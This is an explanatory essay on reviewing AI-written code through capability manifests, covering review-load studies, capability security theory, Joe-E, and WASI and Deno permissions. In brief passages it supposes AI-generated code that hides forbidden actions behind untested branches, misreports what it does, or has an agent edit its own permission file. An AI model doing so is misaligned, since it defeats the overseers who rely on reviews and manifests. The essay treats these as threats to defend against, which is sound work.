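# Reviewing AI-generated code by the capabilities it declares

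## The proposal and the terms it needs

A capability manifest lists the files a program may read or write, the machines on the network it may contact, the other programs it may start, and the passwords and keys it may use. Phones show users something similar when an app requests access to the camera or contacts. Developers also write manifests for browser extensions and plug-ins. Both people and machines can read these manifests, so an operating system, a compiler or the runtime that executes the program can refuse anything not listed.

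AI now writes code faster than people can read it, which suggests a further use for such lists. People would review the manifest, which is short, and automated checks would ensure that the code complies with it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) similarly argues for having the AI model write in a programming language that rules out forbidden actions, instead of trying to make the model itself trustworthy.

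A small example makes this concrete. A company asks an AI coding agent for an invoice exporter, a program that runs every night, adds up the day's invoices and reports the totals. The code might run to several hundred lines, with many thousands more in the libraries it uses. Its capabilities, in plain words, are these:

- read the files in the invoices folder;
- write one summary file, replacing yesterday's;
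- exchange data with one host, the machine that runs the company's accounting system.

For simplicity, assume that the accounting host accepts totals from inside the company's network without a password, so nothing else belongs on the list. The exporter has no reason to delete an invoice, open the neighboring payroll folder, start another program or contact any other host.

In the strong form of the proposal, somebody approves the three-line manifest and nobody reads the code. In the weak form, the manifest determines which code people read. A tool compares the manifest before and after each change and shows the *capability diff*, meaning the capabilities that the change adds or removes. If the agent rewrites how the exporter rounds its totals, the diff is empty and the change can be merged once its tests pass. If the agent adds a second network host, the diff shows a new line and a person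 reads the code behind it. The strong form would save far more time, but nobody would be reading the code to catch a misleading manifest.

Both forms are part of a current dispute over human code review, described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). The software company StrongDM instructs its coding agents that humans must not review code. The security foundation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require human review of every change. The strong form still requires a person to approve something, but it would be more familiar to StrongDM's engineers than to Debian's.

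### How far writing has outrun reading

The fullest record comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm through 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can look over before it goes in. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI. The volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

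The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size.

The firm had no cap on its AI spending and pushed adoption hard, so its numbers are probably towards the high end. He and colleagues also found no rise in the share of changes that reverted earlier ones. Reverts are a coarse measure that misses slow damage, but this data doesn't support the claim that thinner review has already seriously damaged software.

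Developers elsewhere report the same pressure. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 of them at a large multinational in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare with the time before AI, 60% encountered oversized changes more often and 13% less often. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. AI reviewers had not obviously reduced the load. Developers who used them reported slightly more trouble keeping up, perhaps because overloaded developers are more likely to use them.

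Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the amount of code submitted by regular contributors to open-source AI projects rose by a median of 183% from early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use, but human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate on those changes and to 36% on changes with signs of AI use. Some of that drop may be because bots now make the minor comments.

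*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that GitHub, the main host for shared code, counted more than 17 million pull requests from AI agents in June 2026 alone. GitHub now lets project maintainers cap pull requests from outsiders or switch them off. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged there as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and it sells the tool. Anthropic concedes that lines of code exaggerate the gain in productivity. They are still close to the right measure of the burden on people who review the code.

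The evidence supports fairly well the claim that people now give each line of code less attention, but not the claim that human review has disappeared. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in public GitHub projects, the share of agent-written pull requests that got no review fell from over half to roughly 12% by February 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. Agents' changes also merged faster than people's in every month of the study. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites earlier large-scale work with the same result, even though the agents' changes were bigger. These changes could have merged quickly because they were easy or because nobody read them closely, and merge times alone can't show which.

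Besides the volume of code, reviewers face the difficulty of knowing whether they understand it. Diomidis Spinellis (2026) points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a programmer working unaided has to understand unfamiliar code before changing it, so a working change is some evidence of understanding. Someone who approves an AI's change after it passes the automated tests faces no such check, and may sincerely believe they understand it even if they don't. The change's original author may not be able to explain it either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% said it had become more common to meet authors who could not explain their own change, while 26% said it had become less common.

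### Capability, permission and authority

Security researchers developed most of the vocabulary for this decades before AI-generated code existed. In the strict sense, a *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. A file name is not a capability, because any program can make one up. An open file that one program passes to another comes close, because it lets the recipient use that file but no others. Some tools use the word more loosely. In Capslock, Google's analyser for the Go programming language, a capability is a kind of privileged operation that code can reach, such as using the network. A manifest may list either sort, but "can use the network" is a much weaker statement than "holds a connection to the accounting host and nothing else".

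The most important distinction for manifests is between permission and authority. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro define *permission* as what a program may do directly to the objects it can reach. *Authority* covers every effect the program can cause, including effects through other programs. In their example, Alice may read the password file on a Unix machine and Bob may not. If Alice is willing to send Bob copies, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. Bob's authority therefore depends on how Alice behaves, which can't be determined from a list of Bob's permissions.

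The invoice exporter is in Bob's position. It has permission to post totals to the accounting host. If the accounting system automatically pays whatever totals arrive, the exporter has authority to move money, even though its manifest doesn't mention payments.

Much of the power that ordinary programs hold is *ambient authority*, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), define as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program tries to open a file, it presents no credential. The system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program is running under. They compare this to a door that has no key and opens by itself for anyone allowed through. A developer who runs an AI-written script in the usual way gives it the same access the developer has, including to documents, saved passwords and the network.

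How much of that reach a program needs depends on how it receives its inputs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program gets two names. It cannot know in advance which names it will get, so it must be able to open any file the user can open. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files itself and passes them over already open. The copy on disk is the same. An accurate manifest for `cp` would have to list every file the user can open, while one for `cat` could list the two files it receives. So the design of a program limits how short and specific its manifest can be, and in AI-written code the AI picks the design. (Some languages, such as the restricted version of Java called Joe-E, push programmers towards the `cat` style.)

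*Least privilege* is the principle that code should hold only the power its task needs. Miller and Shapiro note that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's classic statement of it leaves open whether to minimise permission or authority, and that the two differ greatly. Authority is what matters to a reviewer who wants to know what could go wrong.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at the time-sharing company Tymshare that shows why ambient authority is dangerous even when nobody has written bad code. The company's compiler was in a system directory called SYSX and kept statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let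 the compiler open the file because it had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output to any file in SYSX, but some users had good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The staff added a system call that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not keep them separate. Security people now call any program in this position a *confused deputy*. The remedy was to give the compiler one capability for the statistics file and have each user supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability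 for the billing file could not then have passed one to the compiler.

This story gives evidence both for and against the proposal. A manifest for the compiler would have read "may write files in SYSX" and "may write where the user directs". Both lines would have been true, and the compiler did the damage without going beyond them. But Hardy insists that the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the staff added the licence. A reviewer reading that code would have found no fault in it. A capability diff would have shown the change that did the damage, though it is unclear whether anyone looking at it would have thought of the billing file.

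### What has to be true for this to work

A person can safely approve a manifest in place of the code only if four conditions hold. The strong form of the proposal needs all four. In the weak form, a failed condition does less damage only if it still leads somebody to read the code.

The manifest has to be *sound*, meaning that the code cannot exceed it. Otherwise it is only a description, quite possibly written by the same AI that wrote the program. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) assumes for its own design that generated code may be hostile. Such code may hide a forbidden action behind a branch that no test exercises, and misreport anything about itself. Testing the exporter for a week would not rule that out. Something outside the code must block forbidden actions, and it becomes part of the *trusted computing base*, the code that has to be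 correct for the protection to hold. Soundness also has to cover authority (what the code can cause, including through other programs), not just permission (what it may do directly). If the exporter may start the company's mail program, it can send mail even if the manifest doesn't mention mail.

A vague manifest can easily be sound. "May read all files and contact any host" is sound for the exporter, but it would also be sound for most malware. So the manifest also has to be *tight*, meaning that it lists nothing the code does not need. A reviewer who approves a loose manifest permits nearly everything while learning almost nothing about the code. In the weak form, looseness does less obvious harm by hiding later changes. If the exporter already has access to every host, a later change that sends invoices to a stranger's server produces no manifest diff, so nobody reviews it.

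Reviewers also have to understand what they approve. They must notice a line in the manifest, work out what it would let the program do, and recognize when it does not fit the task. How often they succeed should be compared with how often people catch flaws by reading the code itself, since the manifest would replace that reading. Making a manifest tighter can make it harder to understand. The exporter's list has three lines because its job is simple, but a precise manifest for a large web service could run to hundreds, and a reviewer might skim those just as people now skim code.

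Finally, the harms that matter have to show up in the manifest. Suppose the exporter counts every invoice twice, or copies suppliers' bank details into a summary file that the whole office can open. It has still read the right folder, written the right file and contacted the right host, so the manifest shows neither fault. Hu and colleagues give an example from device drivers, the programs that operate hardware. The operating system requests a write to block 100 of a disk, but an AI-written driver writes to block 200 and destroys the data there. The driver is allowed to use that disk and that data, and 200 is a valid address, so every permission check passes. Only a check that compares the command with the original request catches the error. Hu and colleagues propose such a check in a position paper, with no implementation yet. It depends on a written specification of what the driver should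 do with each request, which a manifest doesn't contain. The proposal can still work if tests or other controls catch the harms that involve no new capability. If people were relying on code review to catch them, reading the manifest instead removes that protection.

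## Object-capability languages and review by local reasoning

A programming language can do much to keep code within its manifest. Hardy's remedy for the Tymshare compiler was a separate capability for each file, and an *object-capability language* applies that remedy throughout a program. Files, network connections and stored data are all objects, which combine data with operations called methods. Code can use an object only if it holds a reference to that object, and it can affect things outside itself only through such references.

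Mark Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), describes E, a leading object-capability language. Mettler, Wagner and Close brought E's ideas to Java, which far more programmers know, in *Joe-E* (2010). Every Joe-E program is also a Java program and works with the usual Java tools, but a separate verifier rejects code that breaks Joe-E's extra rules.

### How references become the only source of power

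Object-capability languages depend on *memory safety*. In a language such as C, a program can treat any number as a memory address and reach data it was never given. Java prevents this because code can get a reference only by creating an object or copying a reference it can already reach. Joe-E also bans new native methods, which are parts of a Java program written in a language such as C, because they escape Java's rules. Miller lists four ways an object can come to hold a reference to another object. It may have held the reference from the start, created the other object, received the reference from its own creator, or received it in a message from something that already held it. A reviewer who wants to know how a component might get the accounting connection has to check only those four routes.

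Exceptions, the objects that a program throws when something goes wrong, complicate this. Suppose a component passes a closely guarded capability to a helper, and the helper fails and throws an exception containing that capability. If the component doesn't catch the exception, its caller receives the capability, and nothing in the component's own code would alert a reviewer. Joe-E therefore lets exceptions carry only data that cannot change, which keeps capabilities out of them.

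A reference would still give too much power if its holder could reach inside the object. *Encapsulation* means that the holder can only use the object's public methods. Java lets programmers mark data as private, but its reflection library, which lets a program inspect its own structure, can switch that protection off. Clean-up methods can also get around a class's checks. Suppose a class for odd numbers raises an error instead of creating an object from an even number. An attacker can write a variant whose clean-up method saves the half-built object after the error, which leaves the attacker with an "odd number" whose value is zero. Joe-E bans custom clean-up methods and blocks the dangerous parts of reflection. It also stops code from continuing after a serious error such as running out of memory, since an attacker could provoke one halfway through an update and exploit the inconsistent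 data. With these routes closed, a reviewer can treat an object's public methods as the complete list of what other code can do to it.

Global variables would prevent this kind of local reasoning, because all code in a program can reach them. If one held the accounting connection, a reviewer would have to read every line of the program. Joe-E allows global data only if neither it nor anything it points to can change. Duffy (2015), in *objects as secure capabilities*, describes the same rule in Midori, an experimental operating system at Microsoft. Midori had no global function for reading the time, so a program that needed the time had to obtain a Clock object. Under this rule, a reviewer can conclude that code can't get a capability from a global variable or use a global variable to pass messages to other code.

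The standard library needs the most work. In plain Java, any code can create a file object from a file's name and then read, overwrite or delete that file. This is ambient authority, and none of the rules above removes it. Mettler and colleagues reviewed part of Java's library and allowed only the methods that give callers no power beyond the references they present, which they call *taming*. They removed the method that finds a folder's parent, because code holding one folder could use it to reach the top of the disk. Another Java operation opens a named file inside a given folder, but if the caller supplies an empty value instead of a folder, Java treats the name as a path from the top of the disk. Joe-E replaces this operation with a version that checks for the empty value. After taming, a reviewer can conclude that code starts with no access to files or the network, and that a reference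 to the invoices folder gives access to that folder and its contents, but to nothing above it.

Under these rules, the invoice exporter's manifest can be the list of objects it receives when it starts. The exporter can't open the payroll folder because it never receives it. In Midori, for example, a program's manifest requested capabilities, the system decided whether to grant them, and the program's main function received the resulting objects as inputs. A narrow manifest requires some extra code. An ordinary folder object allows both reading and writing, so somebody has to wrap the invoices folder in an object that allows only reading. Wrapping a strong capability in a weaker one is called *attenuation*.

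Joe-E's rules don't stop code with no capabilities from filling the memory or running forever. Mettler and colleagues set this problem aside because they considered it too hard to solve in the language.

### A log and a purse

These restrictions allow *local reasoning*, which means establishing a property of a whole program by reading a small part of it. Mettler and colleagues illustrate it with a log that lets code add entries but not remove or alter them. The class is about ten lines long. It has a private text buffer and one public method, which adds text to the end of the buffer.

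In Joe-E, a reviewer needs to read only those ten lines. Other code can reach the buffer only through the log object, whose only method adds text, and the class never passes the buffer to other code. This holds even if the rest of the program is hostile. A reviewer can also check that the program logs every incoming network request by reading just the component that receives requests. The reviewer can't tell from the ten lines whether the log entries are true, because any code that holds the log object can add any text to it.

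In plain Java, a reviewer can conclude very little from the same ten lines. Code anywhere in the program could use reflection to access and edit the private buffer. A native method could do the same by writing to memory directly. If the program saves its log to disk, any code could open that file by name. Most code would do none of these things, as Mettler and colleagues acknowledge, but a reviewer has to read the entire program to rule them out.

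The other example is a currency for an online game, where players can trade but should not be able to create money. An ordinary list of permissions has no entry for this rule, which is about behavior. The program has two classes. A Currency object has no methods and serves only as the right to mint money. A Purse holds a balance and a private reference to its currency. Anyone who holds a Currency can create a purse with money in it, but someone who holds only a purse can create just empty purses of the same currency.

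Money moves through a single method, which takes an amount from one purse and adds it to another. Before changing either balance, the method checks that:

- both purses use the same currency;
- the amount isn't negative;
- the source purse has enough money;
- the new balance isn't negative, which would also happen if it grew too large for the computer to store.

The checks on sign prevent players from creating coins. Without them, a player could open an empty purse, have it take minus 100 coins from their main purse, and then throw the new purse away. The main purse would gain 100 coins, and the debt would disappear with the new purse.

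A reviewer who has read these two classes, about thirty lines, knows that trades can't create money, no matter how many thousands of lines the game has or who wrote them. The two classes are the trusted computing base for that one property. A manifest entry such as "one purse" then means precisely that the code can spend money but not mint it. The same technique would improve the exporter's manifest by replacing the general connection to the accounting host with an object whose only method posts one day's total. But someone has to write that object well, and a reviewer has to read it. The purse also doesn't enforce every rule a game might need. For example, any code with a reference to a player's purse can empty it without changing the total amount of money.

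### What code could ever obtain

Mettler and colleagues want a reviewer to be able to set an upper bound on the capabilities that a given block of code could ever obtain, and another on the parts of the program that could ever obtain a given capability. Someone worried about a suspicious component needs the first bound, and someone worried about a valuable resource, such as the payroll folder, needs the second.

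Both come from a graph of the running program, in which each object is a point and an arrow leads from one object to another if the first stores a reference to the second. At any moment, the authority of a piece of code cannot exceed what can be reached by following arrows from the variables in its scope. A reviewer can find out which code could obtain the payroll folder by following the arrows backwards from it. The graph includes indirect paths, so it bounds authority as well as permission, but only within the program. It can't show what the accounting system does with a total after receiving it.

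This bound is crude because it doesn't account for what the objects along the path allow. If the exporter holds the object that posts totals, and that object privately holds the network connection, the graph shows the connection as within the exporter's reach. A reviewer can tighten the bound by reading the posting class and seeing that it never gives the connection away, so a tight bound still requires reading code, though far less of it.

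The graph also shows only one moment, and code may receive more references later. In Java, a method's signature, which gives the types of its inputs and result, limits what anyone can pass to it. Mettler and colleagues describe a picture viewer that downloads plug-ins for new image formats. Each plug-in must offer a method that takes an array of bytes and returns a picture, and must be of a type that stores no changeable data. If the viewer uses the plug-in only through that method, a malicious plug-in can return the wrong picture, but it can't send anything over the network, write a file, or remember one picture while decoding the next. The signature works as a very short manifest, and newer languages such as Scala with tracked capabilities extend the idea.

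An object's declared type can understate its authority when one class extends another. For example, a file object might belong to a subclass that also gives access to cloud storage, and code that received it as a plain file could convert it back to the subclass and use the extra methods. Duffy's team severely restricted such conversions. In Mettler and colleagues' approach, the documentation for each type states the most authority an object of that type may carry, and reviewers check that every subclass stays within that limit.

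### Reviews of working programs

The largest program in the Joe-E paper is Waterken, a server that runs web applications whose owners don't trust one another. It has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java. Waterken must save either all the changes a request makes or none of them. In a game that used the purses above, saving only the receiving purse would create money. The part of the server that saves data therefore has to find every object that changed. It can do this because Joe-E code has no global variables in which to hide a change. Code that calls this part could still cause trouble by keeping a reference to an object and altering it later. The developers declared that such callers must be of an immutable type, and the verifier now enforces this, so people don't have to check every caller for the problem.

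Mettler and colleagues say that in well-designed systems this way of reasoning let reviewers concentrate on a small fraction of the code at a time. They were evaluating their own language, and they give no figures for hours saved or flaws found. Joe-E also does not protect the server's 4,000 lines of Java, nearly a quarter of its code, which need as much care as any Java program.

Krishnamurthy, Mettler and Wagner (2010) describe a review more fully in *Fine-Grained Privilege Separation for Web Applications*. They built a small webmail service from eight components, each responsible for a task such as logging in or deleting a message. They then tried to show that nobody without a user's password could read that user's mail, or change the mailbox except by sending the user a message. They assumed that the attacker might be colluding with the programmers who wrote the components. A reviewer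 of AI-written code would hardly need a more pessimistic assumption.

To check that nobody else could change the mailbox of a user called Alice, the reviewers first looked for components that could directly modify her files. They found only the module that sets up each session and the component that deletes messages, which could modify her files only within her own session. They read the password-checking class and confirmed that it releases a mailbox only for the right password, and only once per session. Then they looked for ways one user's session could influence another's. The objects reachable from two sessions barely overlapped, and only the three classes for creating accounts, checking passwords and sending mail connected the sessions. The reviewers read those classes and checked how other components used the connections. The eight components themselves can't store changeable data,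 so the reviewers could rule out their being used to store messages between users.

The argument relied on trusting the web server, the mail software and the reviewers' own framework. It also did not cover scripts that the service sent to users' browsers, which people still had to audit by hand. The reviewers had designed the framework and written the webmail service, so they knew where to look. Someone new to a large program that an AI had structured would find it harder to review.

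All of this work still relies on people reading code. Adrian Mettler's doctoral thesis, *Language and Framework Support for Reviewably-Secure Software Systems*, defines a system as *reviewably secure* if an experienced programmer with access to the source code can easily verify its security. The Joe-E paper comes closest to the strong form of the proposal by suggesting a division of labor. An expert would design the modules and decide which capabilities each one receives. Less specialized programmers could then write the modules that security no longer depends on, and those modules would only have to pass the verifier. An AI agent could replace those programmers, but the expert would still have a lot of code to read.

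An earlier review, of a program in E, found "many vulnerabilities", according to Miller, who had worked on the project. The program was the DarpaBrowser, a web browser that Marc Stiegler built as a proof of concept. Its design was supposed to keep the rest of the user's machine safe even if the renderer, the plug-in that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen, was malicious. David Wagner and Dean Tribble analyzed the architecture in 2002, with funding from the US defense research agency DARPA. Mettler and colleagues, who include Wagner, write that one group of the vulnerabilities arose because E's designers had accidentally left available a number of library methods that broke the capability rules.

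A mistake in taming is worse than a mistake in one program, because it gives the same unlisted power to every program that can call the method. Reviewers who trust the rules will then reach wrong conclusions even if they reason correctly. Mettler and colleagues call taming a substantial weakness of their approach and say they may have made similar mistakes. The *Joe-E* code repository records a flaw in the language's own file library. The library refused file names that would lead out of a folder, but it mishandled names containing a null byte, a character that marks the end of a text in C. Java checked the whole name and accepted it, but the underlying C code read only the part before the null byte, which was a different, forbidden name. Until the developers fixed the bug, a reference to one folder could give access to files outside it.

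### Why so few programmers use these languages

Object-capability languages still exist, but none has become mainstream. The list *Awesome Object Capabilities and Capability-based Security* includes Pony and Newspeak. The essay *delegation of authority from the systems programming perspective* (2022) attributes the lack of mainstream adoption to researchers' failure to get the ideas to working programmers. Mike Hearn (2025), in *Why not object capability languages?*, instead blames serious design problems in capabilities themselves.

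Midori's experience partly supports Hearn. Its team included designers of earlier capability systems, so its difficulties can't be explained by ignorance of the research. Programmers there commonly let "big bags" of capabilities accumulate and passed them around together, since handing over 15 separate objects every time a component needs 15 capabilities is tedious. Duffy recommends grouping related capabilities sensibly, but a bundle also tends to give code capabilities it doesn't need, which makes the manifest too broad. He adds that the team never got to prove the model's security at scale.

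By contrast, Mettler and colleagues found Joe-E's restrictions no serious problem in the programs they wrote. But they were experts in the approach, and they name other programmers' unfamiliarity with capability design as the greatest challenge in using the language. Both explanations for slow adoption are therefore probably partly right. Better teaching would help, but people who know the ideas can still find the bookkeeping a burden.

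Libraries are a harder problem. *Google Caja*, an account of a project to bring object capabilities to JavaScript, explains that most languages are full of implicit singletons, objects that exist once and that all code can reach. Someone has to find and remove each of them. Joe-E's designers tamed only a small part of Java's library, though they say it was enough for useful programs. They hoped that future tools would check or automate taming decisions.

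Old code raises a similar problem. Most existing Java isn't valid Joe-E, and Joe-E's designers never intended to convert it. In a keynote at the NDSS security conference, Wallach (2026) made the same point about memory safety, that rewriting legacy software is expensive. The usual reply is to convert it gradually. An ordinary Java application can accept plug-ins written in Joe-E, which protects it from the plug-ins, and its owners can then rewrite other parts. Miller adds that a system can confine old programs from outside without changing them. A tool called Polaris ran Excel in a separate Windows account and gave it access to the file the user had chosen to open. Polaris could not divide that access within Excel, so a macro in a spreadsheet had the same access as Excel itself.

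The case for accepting these drawbacks has become stronger as programs have come to depend on more outside code. In *designing least authority javascript apps*, Van Cutsem cites the September 2025 Shai-Hulud attack on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. He also cites a newsletter's estimate that the average npm package brings in 79 others. In ordinary JavaScript, any of these packages may be able to use the files and network connections of the program that loads it.

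One of the objections is also weaker for AI-written code. Joe-E's designers intended it for new code, and a program that an AI agent has just written is new. A developer can have the agent revise its code until the verifier accepts it, which takes little of the developer's patience. But the exporter's few hundred lines rely on thousands of lines of library code that people wrote assuming ambient authority. Until someone tames those libraries, replaces them or confines them from outside, a reviewer has to assume that they can do anything the whole program can do.

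## Manifests enforced at run time: WASI and Deno

A runtime, the software that executes a program, can confine library code without changes to that code. The program has to go through the runtime to open a file or contact a host, and the runtime can refuse. This is how both WASI, a standard for programs compiled to the WebAssembly format, and Deno, a runtime for JavaScript and its typed variant, TypeScript, work. Both are in production use and produce manifests that a person could review.

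### From a WebAssembly module to a running program

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from Rust, Go, C and many other languages. A *module*, the basic unit of WebAssembly code, can do arithmetic and change its own memory, but WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file or sending data over a network. To do either, the module has to call a function supplied by the *host*, the program running it. The module's binary lists its *imports*, which are all the functions it needs from outside, with the types of their inputs and results.

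If the invoice exporter were a WebAssembly program, the compiler would list its imports in the binary. For each import, the host could supply the real function, a restricted version, or one that always returns an error. If the host supplied nothing for an import, the program would not start. Once running, the exporter could affect the outside world only through the functions the host had chosen.

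WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, standardizes these imports so that one program can run on many hosts. According to WASI's *Security*, code running under it has no ambient authority. The host grants access to files through *preopened directories*. It opens a directory before the program starts and passes the program a reference to it, much as the command shell opens the files for `cat`. The program can then open files inside that directory but cannot name a file elsewhere. The host also decides whether the program may write. In Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, a read-only directory lets code read everything beneath it but not change, create or delete anything.

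A reviewer can learn more from the import list in WASI 0.2 than in 0.1. In version 0.1, a module imports general functions such as "read from an open file", and the binary doesn't show which files the host will open. Version 0.2, released in January 2024, introduced *components*, which come with a typed description of their interfaces. File access, networking, environment variables, clocks and random numbers are now separate imports, so a component that doesn't import networking can't open a network connection. A component's *world* lists everything it imports and everything it exports, meaning the functions it offers to others. A reviewer can read the imports from the finished binary instead of relying on what the program's author, human or AI, wrote about it.

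The current WASI release is 0.3, and version 0.3.0 is dated June 11, 2026. It mainly improves how components wait for slow operations, but it also changes how they get network access. The Bytecode Alliance's *Migrating from WASI 0.2 to WASI 0.3* shows that the function that opened a connection in 0.2 required a network handle as an input. A reviewer could follow that handle through the code, as with references in Joe-E. In 0.3 the handle is gone, and the host grants network access to the component as a whole. The host can still refuse access, but a function's inputs no longer show whether it can use the network.

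Many programs do not yet use this version. WASI's *Releases* reports that most toolchains still target 0.2 and that 0.1, where the import list is least informative, remains widely used in production.

### Deno's permissions

Node.js, the older runtime for JavaScript outside the browser, gives a program and all its packages full access to files and the network. Deno denies both by default. The person starting the program adds a flag for each kind of access it needs, and Deno's permission reference describes how to narrow each one:

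| Flag | What it allows | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| `--allow-read` | Reading files and listing folders | By file or folder |
| `--allow-write` | Writing files | By file or folder |
| `--allow-net` | Contacting other machines and accepting connections | By host and port |
| `--allow-env` | Environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys | By name or the start of a name |
| `--allow-run` | Starting other programs (subprocesses) | By program |
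| `--allow-ffi` | Loading native libraries | By file or folder |
| `--allow-sys` | Information about the machine, such as its memory | By function |
| `--allow-import` | Loading code from the web | By host |

A Deno `--allow` flag with no value grants the whole category. Matching `--deny` flags take priority, so a developer can allow a folder but exclude one file in it. Deno advises treating `--allow-run` and `--allow-ffi` as full access, because subprocesses and native libraries run outside its checks.

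If a program started from a terminal needs a permission it lacks, Deno pauses and prompts the user. The user can type "y" to allow the request, "n" to refuse it, or a capital "A" to allow everything in that category. The user can therefore grant access to every host when prompted about only one. The exporter runs at night with no terminal attached, so Deno would refuse the request without a prompt.

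Long lists of flags are awkward to review, and they may appear only in the command that starts the program. Since version 2.5, released in September 2025, Deno has let developers store named *permission sets* in the project's configuration file, `deno.json`. Deno applies a set only if the command includes the `-P` flag. It requires the flag because a script could edit the file to raise its own permissions. The AI agent that writes the program could edit the file too, so a company relying on this manifest would need a person to approve changes to it. Someone would also have to check the command that starts the program, because the `-A` flag grants every permission regardless of what the file contains.

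Deno programs need no permission to keep data between runs in built-in storage, or to load npm packages and modules from seven default sites. One of these sites serves GitHub's gists, short files that any GitHub user can publish. Deno's developers chose the seven sites because they don't expect code to be able to leak data through the addresses it requests from them. Once loaded, the code is subject to the usual permission checks. The manifest therefore limits what code can do but doesn't identify which code will run. To control that too, a developer can record the exact package versions in a lockfile and tell Deno to load nothing new.

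### The exporter's manifest in both systems

In Deno, the exporter's manifest is a permission set with three entries:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "exporter": {
      "read": ["./invoices"],
      "write": ["./summary.csv"],
      "net": ["accounting.internal:443"]
    }
  }
}
```

The company would start the program with `deno run -P=exporter exporter.ts`. Each entry corresponds to one line of the plain-language manifest, and a reviewer can see that the exporter may not change or delete an invoice. The network entry names the accounting host but lets the exporter send that host any request, even one unrelated to daily totals. The read entry can also let the exporter read files outside the invoices folder, because Deno checks the location of a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) and usually ignores where it leads. If somebody had put a link to a payroll file in the invoices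 folder, the exporter could read that file. It couldn't create the link itself, because that takes unrestricted read and write access.

The WASI manifest comes in two parts. The first is the world, which the developer writes and the compiler builds into the component:

```wit
package company:billing;

world exporter {
  include wasi:filesystem/imports@0.3.0;
  import wasi:http/client@0.3.0;
  export wasi:cli/run@0.3.0;
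}
```

The first line inside the world brings in the functions for working with files. The second lets the component make web requests, and the third offers the function that the host calls to start it. A reviewer can conclude that the exporter can't read environment variables, start another program, or open any network connection except through the web client.

But the world doesn't mention the invoices folder or the accounting host, and it doesn't distinguish reading from writing. A program that copied the payroll folder to a stranger's server could have exactly the same world. That information is in the second part of the manifest, the grants, which the person deploying the component makes in whatever form the host accepts. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* documents a readable format for Wassette, a runtime for tools that AI agents use. In that format, the exporter's grants would be:

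```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "Invoice exporter"
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
      - uri: "fs://invoices/**"
        access: ["read"]
      - uri: "fs://summary.csv"
        access: ["read", "write"]
  network:
    allow:
      - host: "accounting.internal"
```

A reviewer learns about as much from this policy as from the Deno permission set. The policy also lets the exporter read yesterday's summary, which is harmless here. But someone else could deploy the same component with much broader grants. *CLI option for read-only directory* (simonw, 2024) described how Wasmtime's `--dir` option, which preopens a folder from the command line, also let the program write there. In the example, a Python program overwrote the file containing the interpreter running it. An exporter deployed with that option could have deleted the invoices, even though its world would have been the same.

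A tool that shows capability diffs for WASI therefore has to compare the grants as well as the world. If an AI agent changes the exporter to use a second host, the world stays the same and only the policy gains a line. In Deno the new host would appear in `deno.json`.

WASI makes it easier to check whether a manifest grants more than the program needs. The Deno file records what the program may do, but not whether its code tries to do it, so the exporter's `net` entry could stay in the file after the exporter stopped using the network. With WASI, a reviewer could compare the policy with the component's imports and see a network grant that the component can't use. The comparison is only by category, so it wouldn't reveal that the exporter had permission for ten hosts and used one.

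Developers can lose some of this advantage by choosing a ready-made world. The standard world for command-line programs, `wasi:cli/command`, imports files, environment variables, network sockets, clocks and random numbers. An AI agent might well choose it because it suits almost any program, but for the same reason a reviewer learns little from seeing it declared.

A reviewer can learn much more from a custom import. The company could replace the general web client with an import called `company:accounting/daily-total`, whose only function posts one day's total. The exporter would then be unable to send the accounting system anything else, and a reviewer could see this limit in the exporter's world. This import is the WASI counterpart of the posting object in Joe-E. Once a person has reviewed the code behind the import, many programs can share it.

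### Which code shares the permissions

Suppose the exporter uses an outside package to parse the invoice files. In Deno, all code on the same thread has the same permissions, so the package can read every invoice and send requests to the accounting system. It still can't send invoices to a server its author chooses, which is a substantial improvement on Node.js. But the package needs none of the exporter's permissions, and the manifest doesn't show this.

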